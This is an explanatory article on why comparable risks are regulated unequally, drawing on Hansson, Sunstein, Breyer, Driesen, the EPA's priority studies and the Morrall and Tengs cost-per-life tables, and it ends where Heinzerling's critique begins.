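# Selective attention to risk in public policy: why comparable harms are regulated unequally, and how consistency objections are judged

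## What selective attention to risk means

Travelling by train or car carries a small chance of dying in a crash. Driving is far more dangerous per mile, but governments regulate trains more strictly. On Britain's main railway lines, track equipment can brake a train whose driver passes a red signal. Nothing comparable stops a motorist who runs a red light, and anyone with a licence may buy a car that can reach twice the national speed limit.

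Public policy contains many pairs of comparable harms that are regulated unequally. One common explanation is selective attention, meaning that regulators, the news media or the public focus on some risks and neglect others, for whatever reason. This matters because an inspector who spends the week on a small danger has no time that week for a large one. It also gives opponents of almost any new rule an objection: why restrict this and not that? People raise it about drugs, guns, dangerous sports, and the rules that bar children under 16 from social media in Australia and the United Kingdom. The strength of the objection depends on what exactly the speaker is comparing, and the word "risk" causes the most confusion in these comparisons.

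### Five senses of "risk"

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguished five meanings of "risk" and illustrated each with the example of smoking.

- **An unwanted event that may or may not happen.** Lung cancer is one of the risks that smokers face.
- **The cause of such an event.** Smoking is itself a health risk, the biggest in industrialised countries.
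- **The probability of the event.** A smoker's risk of losing years of life to the habit may be as high as 50 percent.
- **The expected harm**, which combines the probability with a measure of how bad the event would be. In this sense the total risk from smoking is higher than from any other cause that risk analysts have examined.
- **A decision made with known probabilities.** Researchers know the odds of smoking-related diseases so well that choosing to smoke counts as a "decision under risk". Where nobody knows the odds, decision theorists speak of a decision under uncertainty.

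Expected harm is the standard meaning in professional risk analysis. The calculation is a single multiplication:

expected harm = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

A chemical plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 200 people has an expected harm of 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 deaths a year, or one death every five years on average. If several kinds of accident could happen, the analyst multiplies the probability of each by the deaths it would cause and adds the results.

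Mathematicians have calculated such averages since the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is recent. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007, last revised 2022), Hansson traces this usage to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power plants. Some analysts now regard it as the only correct use of the word. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, called that attitude "linguistic imperialism", and ordinary speakers still use the word as they always have. But anyone who wants to compare risks has to settle on a meaning first.

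In what follows, *risk* means the chance of a harm together with its severity, and *expected harm* means the chance multiplied by the severity. The two need separate names because the multiplication loses information. Suppose one person dies every five years at a road junction near the chemical plant. The junction's expected harm is 0.2 deaths a year, the same as the plant's. Residents might still fear the plant more, since one explosion could wipe out a whole neighbourhood, and this would not be an arithmetical mistake.

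Hansson raised a more serious objection, that expected harm leaves out who bears a risk and whether they agreed to it. He imagined a polluting factory in Sweden whose benefits to the whole population may outweigh the total damage to health. The people next door suffer all of the damage and get only a small share of the benefits, but a standard calculation adds up the benefits and harms as though they all fell on one person. He thought the public often objects to the act of imposing a risk while experts respond by discussing its size. His argument is a strong objection to treating expected harm as enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but a much weaker one to using it to measure the risk's size.

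### What it means to regulate a risk strictly

A government can reduce a risk by banning its cause, as the United States did with the pesticide DDT and with lead in petrol. It can set an age limit, as most countries do for buying alcohol, or a technical safety standard, such as a crash test that new cars must pass. It can also give a company a general duty to keep people safe and let it work out how. Warnings and taxes are gentler because the buyer still decides. In *Empirically Informed Regulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes Executive Order 13563, which directs US federal agencies to look for gentler methods, including warnings, disclosure requirements and default rules. Default rules settle what happens to people who make no choice.

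Strictness is harder to define than form. It depends on how much of the risky activity a rule still allows, how many people or products the rule covers, how heavy the penalty is and how often officials catch offenders. A rule can be strict in one of these respects and lax in another. For example, an age limit that shopkeepers ignore may change behaviour less than a modest tax that nobody can avoid.

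The political scientist Christopher Hood, with Rothstein and Baldwin, described this more systematically in *The Government of Risk*. They asked why governments go after some risks aggressively and respond only modestly to others, and they divided any system of control into gathering information, setting standards and changing behaviour. (An earlier paper by Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, *Where risk society meets the regulatory state* (1999), used the words "detector", "director" and "effector" for what look like the same jobs.) On a road, the posted speed limit is the standard, cameras gather the information, and fines are meant to change how people drive. A country with a low limit and no cameras has a strict standard but a lax system. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019), the book also distinguishes the size of a regime, meaning how much regulation is in place,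 from its structure and from its style, meaning the attitudes and working habits of the people who run it.

The stricter of two rules is easiest to identify when both take the same form, such as two age limits or two limits on exposure to a chemical. Ranking a ban against a tax requires a judgement about how much of the activity continues under each.

Leaving a risk unregulated is also different from regulating it weakly, a distinction the legal scholar David Driesen (2001) emphasizes in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, a study of American pollution law. In its first two decades of work under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants. Congress lost patience in 1990 and listed 189 itself. Those figures concern which risks get listed. How strictly the agency controls each one is a separate matter, and Driesen notes that the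 EPA has regulated many chemicals but banned very few. A complaint that the government "ignores" a risk may therefore mean either that no rule exists or that the rule is weak.

### Attention, inconsistency and objection

People who argue about unequal rules tend to confuse three things. *Selective attention* concerns which risks people notice. *Regulatory inconsistency* occurs when a government regulates two comparable risks with different strictness and no relevant difference between them explains the gap. A relevant difference is one that gives a reason to treat the cases differently, given the rule's purpose. The *consistency objection* is the argument that a rule against one harm is faulty because the government leaves a comparable harm alone.

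Even careful writers can confuse the question of which risks get regulated with the question of how strictly they are regulated. Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, listed "random agenda selection" and "inconsistency" as separate faults in his book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. Yet as Driesen points out, Breyer opens his discussion of agenda selection with the EPA's failure to regulate more than a small fraction of 60,000 toxic chemicals, and closes it with an example of a rule he thinks too strict.

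Each of the three can occur alone. An example for attention is the response to a train derailment that killed four people at Hatfield, north of London, in October 2000. In *Risk and Reason*, Sunstein (2002) reports that about a third of rail travellers switched to the roads, which were far more dangerous. No law required them to switch, and the change didn't depend on anyone arguing about one. Some passengers surely left because of delays, since the company that ran the track slowed trains across the network after the crash. But to the extent that people switched out of fear, they were attending to one danger and overlooking a bigger one.

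Attention can be misdirected even when risks are the same size. Hansson describes a hypothetical case in which 1,000 people have been exposed to each of three chemicals. The first gives five of them a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify every victim. The second raises the leukaemia rate from 1.0 to 1.5 percent, which is also five extra cases, but they show up only in the statistics. The third raises the lung cancer rate from 10.0 to 10.5 percent, again five extra cases, but the increase can't be distinguished from random variation. Newspapers would probably not give all three the same coverage.

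Inconsistency without neglect is less familiar but not rare. When officials weigh a rule's benefits against its costs, they usually reduce the value of later benefits by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, describe American practice as erratic. The government used 3 percent for a rule on lead-based paint and a different rate for drinking water. At 3 percent, a life saved 20 years from now counts as 0.55 of a life saved today, and at 7 percent it counts as 0.26, so a strict rule that passes the test at one rate may fail it at the other. Both risks had the government's full attention, but the rules are inconsistent if nothing about paint and water justifies using different rates.

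Two institutions could also give equal risks the same attention but regulate them differently because they use different methods to assess risk. The review *Risk Regulation, Management* found that approaches to risk varied widely within the British government. The Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplaces, combined numbers with qualitative judgement to decide which risks were tolerable, while other sectors, such as transport, relied heavily on numbers.

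A consistency objection can be unfounded. Suppose a motorist fined for driving without a seat belt protests that city buses have no belts for passengers. Officials know this, but buses are heavy and slow, and many of their passengers are standing or about to get off. If those are good reasons to treat buses differently, the rules are consistent and officials have not neglected the risk to bus passengers.

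Keeping the three apart also guards against inferring unequal concern from unequal rules or budgets. Driesen warns that one cannot tell an agency's priorities from its results. If the EPA tries to regulate a harmful substance in petrol and a court blocks it, the substance stays unregulated despite the agency's attention. He also notes that the federal government spends more on Superfund, the programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, than on carrying out the Clean Air Act, although the EPA ranks hazardous waste as the less urgent problem. The government itself pays to clean up many waste sites because it is so hard to work out which firms are responsible for them. Under the Clean Air Act, it mostly writes the rules and private firms bear the cost. Counting public and private money together, Americans spend far more on clean air.

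### Sunstein's diagnosis

In "Which Risks First?" (*University of Chicago Legal Forum*, 1997), Sunstein suggested that selective attention may be the main problem of modern regulation. He objects to how regulation is distributed, while most critics think there is too much or too little of it. As Driesen reports his position, government controls many problems too tightly and a few too loosely, and a better allocation would save more lives for the same money, or as many lives for less.

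Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, argued that officials suffer from selective attention just as ordinary people do, and that this makes some rules backfire. An agency that thinks only about fuel economy can push carmakers towards lighter cars that protect their occupants less in a crash. One that thinks only about cancer can keep a food additive off the market and leave shoppers with a substitute that is dangerous in some other way. Sunstein (1998), in *Selective Fatalism*, turned to the public, which treats some risks as "background noise" and worries enormously about others that are quantitatively identical. He proposed starting with the number of "decently livable life years" a regulation might save. The measure is deliberately blunt, which is useful because it forces its users to consider risks that nobody was discussing.

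Driesen mainly disputes the evidence that governments set poor priorities. Reformers such as Sunstein and Breyer relied on figures showing that some rules cost far more per life saved than others. These figures reflect how strict the rules are, not which problems the government took up first or never took up. A government could address its dangers in perfect order, worst first, and still regulate every one of them badly. Sunstein also pointed out that American agencies start to regulate at different levels of cancer risk, but he conceded in the same passage that a single threshold might not make sense across different contexts, which greatly weakens the example. Driesen concluded in 2001 that nobody yet knew whether the United States had a serious problem with its priorities.

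Driesen's own history partly supports Sunstein, though. An agency that covered seven air pollutants in two decades, when Congress could name 189, was plainly not attending to most of them. Driesen attributes the slowness of such work largely to missing data and to pressure from industry and the courts, and he may well be right. If so, inattention was only a small part of the cause of this neglect.

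## Why some risks get regulated and others do not

Governments may neglect a risk for reasons other than missing data and industry pressure. Psychologists trace unequal regulation to the way individuals judge danger. Other researchers study how fears spread from person to person, or blame the design of legislatures and agencies. More than one explanation can apply to the same case. An agency may ignore a gas that seeps into houses both because voters don't worry about it and because no statute requires the agency to act. The main cause still matters, because better public information would help if people misjudge the risk but would do little if the law prevents the agency from acting.

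### How individuals judge danger

People often estimate how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, a shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Most people can remember a plane crash, but few can name anyone killed by radon, a radioactive gas that rises from the ground into buildings and causes lung cancer. People are therefore likely to overestimate the risk of flying and underestimate the risk of radon. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) point out in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that the shortcut may still be the best option for someone with little time and no statistics. It fails when the incidents in the news are a poor sample of those that happen.

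People also care about what kind of risk they face. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants also rated each risk on nine qualities, including whether people choose it, whether they can control it and whether it kills many at once. Two underlying factors accounted for most of the variation in these nine ratings.

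Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, called these factors dread and the unknown. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and unfairly distributed. A hazard counts as unknown if it is new, invisible or takes years to show its effects. A teaching table in Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, adapted from Slovic, contrasts nuclear power with X-rays on dread and genetically engineered food with bees on the unknown. In related surveys, both experts and lay people put nuclear power at or near the worst end of almost every scale. They disagreed about how risky it was overall because the experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths much more closely.

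Dread matters most for policy. Slovic reported that the more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. This finding shows which rules would be popular, but not why a government adopted a particular one. The original sample was small and came from a single organisation, and some hazards that were new in 1978 no longer are. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokolowska and Rey, 2025) repeated it with a list updated to include contemporary concerns, and had every participant rate the risks and benefits of 24 activities.

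People can also ignore the odds of an outcome that frightens them, a tendency Sunstein (2002) named in *Probability Neglect*. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) describe two experiments that show this in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*. In one, people read a vivid description of a cancer risk from arsenic in water and said how much they would pay to remove it. The amount did not vary even when one risk was ten times the other. In the other, people named a price for accepting a painful but harmless electric shock, and the price was the same for a 1 percent chance as for a certainty. Sunstein adds that people who neglect probability may also treat a risk as non-existent when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial.

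These findings do not explain why people demand a law at one time rather than another, since a buried chemical dump is just as dreadful in the decade before they do. The findings also do not explain why millions of people come to hold the same belief within a few months.

### How a fear spreads

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public concern, and looked for the answer in psychology, society and culture together. Kuran and Sunstein described in detail one way this can happen, which they called an availability cascade. When people express a fear, the danger comes to mind more easily, and this persuades more people to express the fear. Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York.

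Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into the canal. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were later built. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers began reporting residents' fears for their health. The EPA confirmed in early 1978 that basements near the dump contained low levels of carcinogens, but judged that they posed no threat.

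An informational cascade occurs when people who know little about a question adopt the apparent beliefs of others, and Kuran and Sunstein see one at this point in the Love Canal case. The residents could not test their own air, and the health department sent figures without explaining them, so residents learned more from a neighbour's alarm than from the official data. Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, went from door to door with a petition and became president of the homeowners' association. Kuran and Sunstein's term for a person in her position is an availability entrepreneur, someone who tries to start or feed a cascade. She later took a child's coffin to the state capitol to keep Love Canal in the news.

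People then came under pressure not to disagree. In a reputational cascade, people repeat the prevailing view to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. New York's health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978 and advised temporary relocation for pregnant women and children under two. Families outside those groups asked why their health counted for less. Residents shouted "You're a murderer!" at Governor Hugh Carey, who was fighting for re-election, and he soon agreed to move 239 families at state expense. Scientists who re-examined the evidence within days thought others were exaggerating the danger. But when new studies in early 1979 reported very high rates of miscarriage and disease, anyone who questioned the data risked fierce criticism.

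The two cascades strengthened each other. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a resident who at first thinks her neighbours are overreacting. As she meets fewer people who will say so and reads fewer sceptical articles, she starts to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. She then joins in, which leaves the next doubter with one fewer ally.

In January 1980 the Justice Department commissioned a study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Someone leaked the results before other scientists had reviewed them, and in May they reached the front page of the *New York Times*. That month residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress passed the Superfund law that year with $1.6 billion for five years, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. The EPA had been drafting a law on waste sites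 before the publicity began, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage.

Love Canal is a less clear example of error than they suggested in 1999, when they wrote that nobody had proved a significant risk to anyone. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, later followed 5,052 former residents and found 304 cancers from 1979 to 1996. That was 0.95 times the number expected from rates in New York State outside New York City, a difference that could easily be chance. Bladder and kidney cancers were 1.44 and 1.48 times the expected numbers, but there were so few cases that chance could explain those too. The study left out cancers diagnosed before 1979, and half the residents were 30 or younger when it began. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls,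 New York*, did find a statistically significant excess of premature births among children born there before the relocation. Some of the fear therefore seems to have had a basis, even though the most alarming claims did not hold up.

The scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, is a clearer example of exaggeration. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The group planned its publicity so that ordinary Americans could not avoid the message, and the television programme *60 Minutes* showed an apple under a skull and crossbones. The EPA estimated the risk at one in 111,000 and later lowered that to one in 250,000. Shops and schools had already removed apples by the time the EPA announced its first figure. Washington State's growers lost at least $125 million in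 six months.

Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that such campaigns can do good. If people who complain about second-hand smoke are seen as fussy, those it bothers may keep quiet until an organised campaign makes complaining respectable. The process can also run in reverse and hide a serious danger, because people hear little about it and those who do worry see no one else worrying. This can help explain why some risks are neglected.

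The account is weaker as evidence than as a description. Kuran and Sunstein say that they picked examples that illustrate the idea well. A fair test would start with a list of hazards, including those that had a frightening news story and an energetic campaigner but never led to a law, and check how often a cascade led to regulation.

### Laws, agencies and lobbies

A government of calm, well-informed people could still regulate risks unequally. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Breyer blamed the public, Congress and the agencies together. Zubler (1994), in a book note of the same title, summarises the three faults Breyer found as random agenda selection and inconsistency, both discussed earlier, and tunnel vision, in which officials pursue a single goal so far that the last bit of safety costs more than it is worth.

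Breyer's example is a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. A final stage of cleaning, at an extra cost of $9.3 million, would have let children safely eat small amounts of the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70. No children ate soil there, because the site was a swamp, and everyone involved agreed that more than half of the volatile chemicals would evaporate by 2000. Officials have their own reasons to demand cleanups like this. Christopher DeMuth, a budget official under President Reagan, argued that regulators fear above all a conspicuous disaster on their watch. They therefore demand a 95 percent reduction in a risk even when a 90 percent reduction would cost half as much. An inspector is rarely blamed for deaths that the wasted money could have prevented elsewhere.

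Breyer thought that politics and publicity made it almost accidental which hazards an agency took up, a problem he called random agenda selection. He compared public and expert opinion in EPA material. The public worried a great deal about industrial pollution of rivers and little about radon, while the agency's experts ranked radon above river pollution. He also found no detailed federal list that ranked health and safety risks by priority.

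The "vicious circle" of the title connects these faults. People misjudge a risk and demand action, and Congress responds with strict but poorly designed laws. Agencies then have to fill gaps in the science with assumptions, which makes their decisions look arbitrary, so the public trusts them less and demands more action. Zubler accepted most of this but doubted that the public judges risk as badly as Breyer believed, citing evidence that workers judge the dangers of their own jobs fairly accurately. If so, the circle should be weaker where people have direct experience of a hazard.

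Some agencies have little choice about their priorities. According to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the EPA gets its authority from a dozen or so environmental laws, each with its own standards and often its own philosophy. Congress may have written one law to make polluters use the best available equipment and another to protect health whatever the cost. An official who concludes that indoor air is more dangerous than waste dumps can't simply move money from one to the other. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, put detailed instructions in statutes first in a list of obstacles to objective priorities that also included political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data.

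Separate laws may also weaken the link between public opinion and regulation. Carpenter (2025), in *Heuristic Agenda Closure in Administrative Government*, cites earlier research that found an "impressive congruence" over time between the priorities of the public and those of Congress. He argues that the growth of administrative agencies qualifies this finding. Agencies do much of the regulating, and they open and close their own agendas.

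Organised interests affect regulation mostly because costs and benefits fall on different numbers of people. If a safety rule would cost five manufacturers £20 million each and prevent £5 worth of harm to each of 50 million consumers, the consumers would gain more in total than the manufacturers would lose. But only the manufacturers have a reason to hire lawyers, which makes such rules less likely to pass. Lobbying can also promote regulation. Kuran and Sunstein describe groups that supply Congress with information, testify at the hearings that follow, and gain new opportunities for publicity from the resulting law. Radon in homes attracts less lobbying of either kind, because it comes from the ground and there is no company to blame.

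Accidents are another common explanation for unequal regulation. Dutch officials use the phrase "risk regulation reflex" for the tendency to respond to an accident or newly discovered risk with strict new rules. According to *The Dutch Risk and Responsibility Programme* (2012), the term came out of a conference in The Hague. In *The Intractable Citizen and the Single-Minded Risk Expert*, Helsloot and Schmidt (2012) attributed the reflex partly to officials who misread what the public wants and partly to experts who think only about the risk they specialize in.

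The Dutch government asked its scientific council how to stop overregulating after accidents, and the council questioned whether this was a regular pattern. In *Physical Safety*, van Asselt, de Goede and colleagues (2012) found that politicians and officials felt strong pressure to act after an accident, but found no valid empirical evidence that this pressure regularly produced excessive rules. After a fireworks depot exploded in the Dutch city of Enschede in 2000, ministers pushed for stricter regulation but later relaxed it, and the official inquiry asked for better enforcement, not new rules. After a military transport plane crashed in 1996, Hercules aircraft continued to carry passengers despite a recommendation that they stop. The Dutch rulebook had also grown fairly steadily, by about 2 percent a year for 30 years, whereas disaster-driven regulation might be expected to grow in jumps.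 A steady total could hide jumps in particular fields, however, so these figures don't rule out a pattern of overregulation after accidents. The evidence for the pattern comes mostly from Britain and the United States, including a study of British crises over two decades which found that a significant number led to disproportionate measures.

### Two attempts to test the explanations

The EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) compared the agency's priorities with its staff's judgement of risk. About 75 EPA managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls, without considering how much each problem would cost to fix. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, harm to ecosystems, and losses such as damaged crops or buildings.

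The rankings did not match the agency's effort. Staff put indoor radon, other indoor air pollution, pesticides, and the depletion of the ozone layer among the serious risks that received relatively little attention. Abandoned hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks received a great deal of effort but ranked medium or low. The staff concluded that the agency's programmes followed public opinion more closely than they followed the estimated risks. Polls at the time fit this:

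| Public concern | Problems |
|---|---|
| High | Chemical waste disposal, water pollution, accidents and air pollution at chemical plants |
| Medium | Oil spills, worker exposure, pesticides, contaminated drinking water |
| Low | Indoor air pollution, consumer products, global warming |

This is good evidence that public concern and agency effort are correlated, but weaker evidence about which causes which, since an agency that spends years warning people about waste dumps may produce some of the concern. Agency effort also depends on Congress, whose separate statutes would keep waste sites funded even if public opinion changed.

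Another limitation of the ranking is that a hazard can rank low because its controls work. The EPA's staff noted that attention to low-risk problems was not necessarily inappropriate, since it might be what kept the risks low. To conclude that the EPA spent too much on waste dumps, one would need to know what would happen if it spent less. The rankings were also informed judgements by staff, not measurements. The study is therefore better evidence that effort did not match the remaining risk than that the EPA's priorities were mistaken.

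The second test comes from Britain. Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin compared nine systems for controlling risks. Regulatory Frontlines lists them as covering attacks by dangerous dogs, reoffending by convicted paedophiles, injuries on local roads, radon in homes and at work, benzene (a carcinogen in vehicle exhaust) in the air and at work, and pesticide residues in food and in drinking water. Radon, benzene and pesticides each appear in two settings, which is helpful because any difference between the rules for radon at home and at work, for example, can't be due to the gas itself.

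Three explanations have been tested against these cases. Under the market failure explanation, governments step in only where people can't easily learn about a risk or avoid it by their own choices, and do no more than necessary. Pesticides in tap water should then have strict rules, because households can't see them or easily avoid them, while radon at home should have lighter ones, because an owner can buy a test. If public opinion drives regulation, dog attacks and paedophiles should attract the strictest rules, whatever the number of victims. If organised interests drive it, the rules should suit whoever is best organised, such as farmers and pesticide makers, or a profession inside the government.

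None of the three explanations accounted for all nine cases. The study found large differences even within one country, and concluded that public opinion, market failure and organised interests shaped different parts of each system to different degrees. Officials' efforts to avoid blame also had an effect. An earlier comparison of four British cases tested only the market failure explanation. It fitted only the regulation of dangerous dogs, and not completely. Some of the other systems had more regulation than it predicted and some had less.

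The authors chose the nine cases instead of drawing them at random, and nine is too few to measure how much each cause contributes. But the cases are enough to undermine any single-cause theory. The results also count against the view, associated with the sociologist Ulrich Beck, that modern societies regulate more because they have become preoccupied with risk in general. A general preoccupation would not explain why the same government handles two risks so differently.

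### Triage or bias

Regulators can answer complaints about selective attention by pointing out that they, like emergency doctors, can't attend to everything at once. An agency has limited staff and money, Congress can debate only so many bills, and an inspectorate that gave every hazard equal time would deal with none of them properly.

The reply justifies choosing some risks over others, but it doesn't justify any particular choice. Hospital triage is sensible because it ranks patients by how much harm the next hour or pound can prevent, rather than by how loudly they complain. The amount of harm that can be prevented may differ a lot from the size of the risk. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people a year and £10 million would save two of them, while another kills ten and the same money would save eight. The second should come first. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the EPA's Science Advisory Board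 reviewed *Unfinished Business* and recommended this approach, telling the agency to look for the greatest opportunities to reduce risk.

An agency can have good reasons to neglect a large risk. It may have no power over the source, nobody may know a remedy that works, or it may be sensible to finish a nearly complete project before starting a more important one. These reasons can be checked. For example, the EPA's lack of legal power over indoor air may excuse the agency, but it raises the question of why Congress has not granted that power.

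Looking at how priorities respond to new information helps to tell triage from bias. A major accident can reveal that a danger was more likely than anyone thought, so paying more attention to it afterwards isn't necessarily irrational. After a fire at a chemical company in Moerdijk in 2011, the Dutch parliament asked for a quick survey of sites where something similar could happen, which van Asselt and colleagues considered a useful reaction. The survey was cheap, and its results could show whether a new rule was needed.

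The American response to the crash of TWA flight 800 in 1996 was poor triage. All 230 people on board died, and rumours of a bomb spread quickly. Kuran and Sunstein report signs that officials doubted the rumours but publicly took them seriously, because denials would have seemed callous. A White House commission proposed extensive new security measures 45 days after it was set up. President Clinton approved most of them within a month, at an estimated direct cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year, although nobody yet knew why the plane had crashed. Investigators concluded in 2000 that a fuel tank had exploded, most likely because of an electrical fault. Airport security might have deserved more money anyway, but the crash was not evidence that it did.

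Bias is harder to detect when nobody takes up a risk, because inaction leaves few records. An agency that has weighed a hazard and postponed it can usually say what it put first, why, and what would change its mind. For most of the air pollutants that the EPA left unregulated before 1990, the question is whether officials could have given such an explanation at the time.

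## Measuring how unequal risk regulation is

Comparing how a government treats two hazards requires a common unit. Economists usually use the cost per life-year saved, which is a measure's cost divided by the years of life it saves. If a £1 million crash barrier prevents the death of one 40-year-old who then lives to 80, it costs £25,000 per life-year. Some researchers count deaths prevented instead, which gives the cost per life saved. Others don't use costs and instead score how strictly two governments treat the same hazard.

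### The argument for equal marginal costs

Suppose a government spends £10 million a year on chimney filters that cost £2 million per life-year saved, so it saves five life-years. A road-safety scheme could use extra money to save life-years at £100,000 each, so the same £10 million would save 100 there. Moving the money would save 95 more life-years at no extra cost.

The same holds for other numbers. Whenever a pound buys more life-years in one programme than in another, moving money to the first programme raises the total saved. Each transfer also narrows the difference, because programmes tend to use up their cheapest opportunities first. Engineers put the first crash barriers on the worst bends, so the hundredth barrier prevents fewer deaths than the first. Once the last pound buys the same number of life-years in every programme, no transfer can raise the total. Economists call the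 cost of saving one more life-year the marginal cost, and say it should be equal across programmes.

Suppose a government spends x of its budget M on roads and the rest on chimneys, and the two programmes save R(x) and C(M − x) life-years. The total, R(x) + C(M − x), is largest where R′(x) = C′(M − x), so that one more pound would save the same number of life-years in either programme. If the first pound spent on one programme would save fewer life-years than the last pound spent on the other, the first programme should get nothing.

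Equal marginal cost is easy to confuse with equal spending or equal average cost. Here is an invented case in which money comes in blocks of £10 million:

| Block of £10 million | Life-years saved on roads | Life-years saved by cleaner water |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 |
| Second | 60 | 20 |
| Third | 30 | 10 |
| Fourth | 15 | 5 |

With £40 million to spend, equal shares save 220 life-years. Spending £30 million on roads and £10 million on water saves 230, the most possible. Yet with that split, a life-year costs about £158,000 on average on the roads and £250,000 in the water programme. Someone who looked only at these averages would want to move the water money to the roads, which would lose 40 life-years and gain 15.

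Tammy Tengs, who studied these questions at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, applied the principle to ten American measures in a 1997 report for the NCPA, a think tank. By her estimate, together they cost $210 million a year and saved 7,645 life-years. She then calculated what the same sum would save under four different orders of priority. Funding the measures that reach the most people first would save 8,999 life-years, the most effective first 8,357, the cheapest first 8,367, and those with the lowest cost per life-year first 9,325. The extra life-years come from small changes as well as large ones. Screening newborn black babies for sickle cell anaemia cost $236 per life-year, but a fifth of them went unscreened. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per life-year, and Tengs listed that rule as fully in force.

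The argument depends on the assumptions that the budget is fixed, that saving life-years is the only goal, and that a life-year counts the same no matter who gains it or when. Critics have disputed each of these assumptions.

### What the cost tables found

In 1986 John Morrall was an economist at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews new federal rules. Morrall, in *A Review of the Record*, looked for every federal rule meant to prevent deaths that came with reasonably complete figures on risks, benefits and costs. He found 44. Agencies had adopted 26 of them, rejected eight and were still considering ten. A few rows of his table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, give an idea of the range:

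| Rule | Status in 1986 | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering column protection in cars, 1967 | Adopted | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Air bags or automatic seat belts, 1984 | Adopted | 1,850 | $300,000 |
| Asbestos at work, 1972 | Adopted | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Arsenic at work, 1978 | Adopted | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
| Benzene from maleic anhydride plants, 1984 | Rejected | 0.029 | $820 million |
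| Formaldehyde at work, 1985 | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

Four rules on car design accounted for 4,030 of the 5,381 lives that the adopted rules would save each year. The largest gap was between safety rules, which prevent accidents, and health rules, all of which dealt with cancer. The median safety rule cost $500,000 per life saved and the median cancer rule $37.6 million. Morrall calculated that, at those costs, $1 billion would save 2,000 lives through safety rules or 27 through cancer rules. He attributed much of the difference to the statutes. The safety laws require protection that is "reasonable" or "practicable", whereas the health laws require something close to absolute protection.

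Morrall also compared the costs with what people give up to avoid danger, such as higher pay for riskier jobs. Estimates from sixteen studies ranged from $400,000 to $9.7 million per life, with a median of $1.7 million. On this basis, he thought about half of the adopted rules were worth their cost.

The second well-known table covers much more than regulation. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) gathered published economic analyses of 587 American measures, from vaccinations and advice on quitting smoking to aircraft safety and limits on benzene. Where they could, they adjusted the estimates to common definitions. The median cost per life-year saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while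 the most expensive cost $99 billion per life-year saved.

Tengs and her supervisor John Graham then asked in 1996 how many more lives the same spending could save if it were allocated better. They used the 185 measures for which they had national figures and asked experts how widely each was in use. Fraiberg and Trebilcock quote the results in *Risk Regulation*, a 1998 article on regulatory reform. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year, prevented about 56,700 premature deaths and saved 592,000 life-years. The same money, better spent, could prevent about 117,000 deaths, or 60,200 more. For example, benzene controls cost about $17 million per life-year, while mammograms cost $17,000, yet 70 percent of American women over 50 were not getting them.

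Graham called the lost lives "statistical murder". The phrase and the 60,000 figure circulated widely in Congress. By 2001, when Graham became head of the OMB office that reviews regulations, the tables already had a determined critic.

### Heinzerling's criticisms and the replies

In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), the Georgetown law professor Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that many of the most expensive rules in Morrall's table had never taken effect. Of the 13 that cost more than $100 million per life saved, agencies had rejected eight, were still considering four, and had adopted only one, a ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed. Agencies had rejected many of the others because the benefits did not justify the costs, so by their own standards, people who cited these rules as regulation's worst failures should have approved of the decisions.

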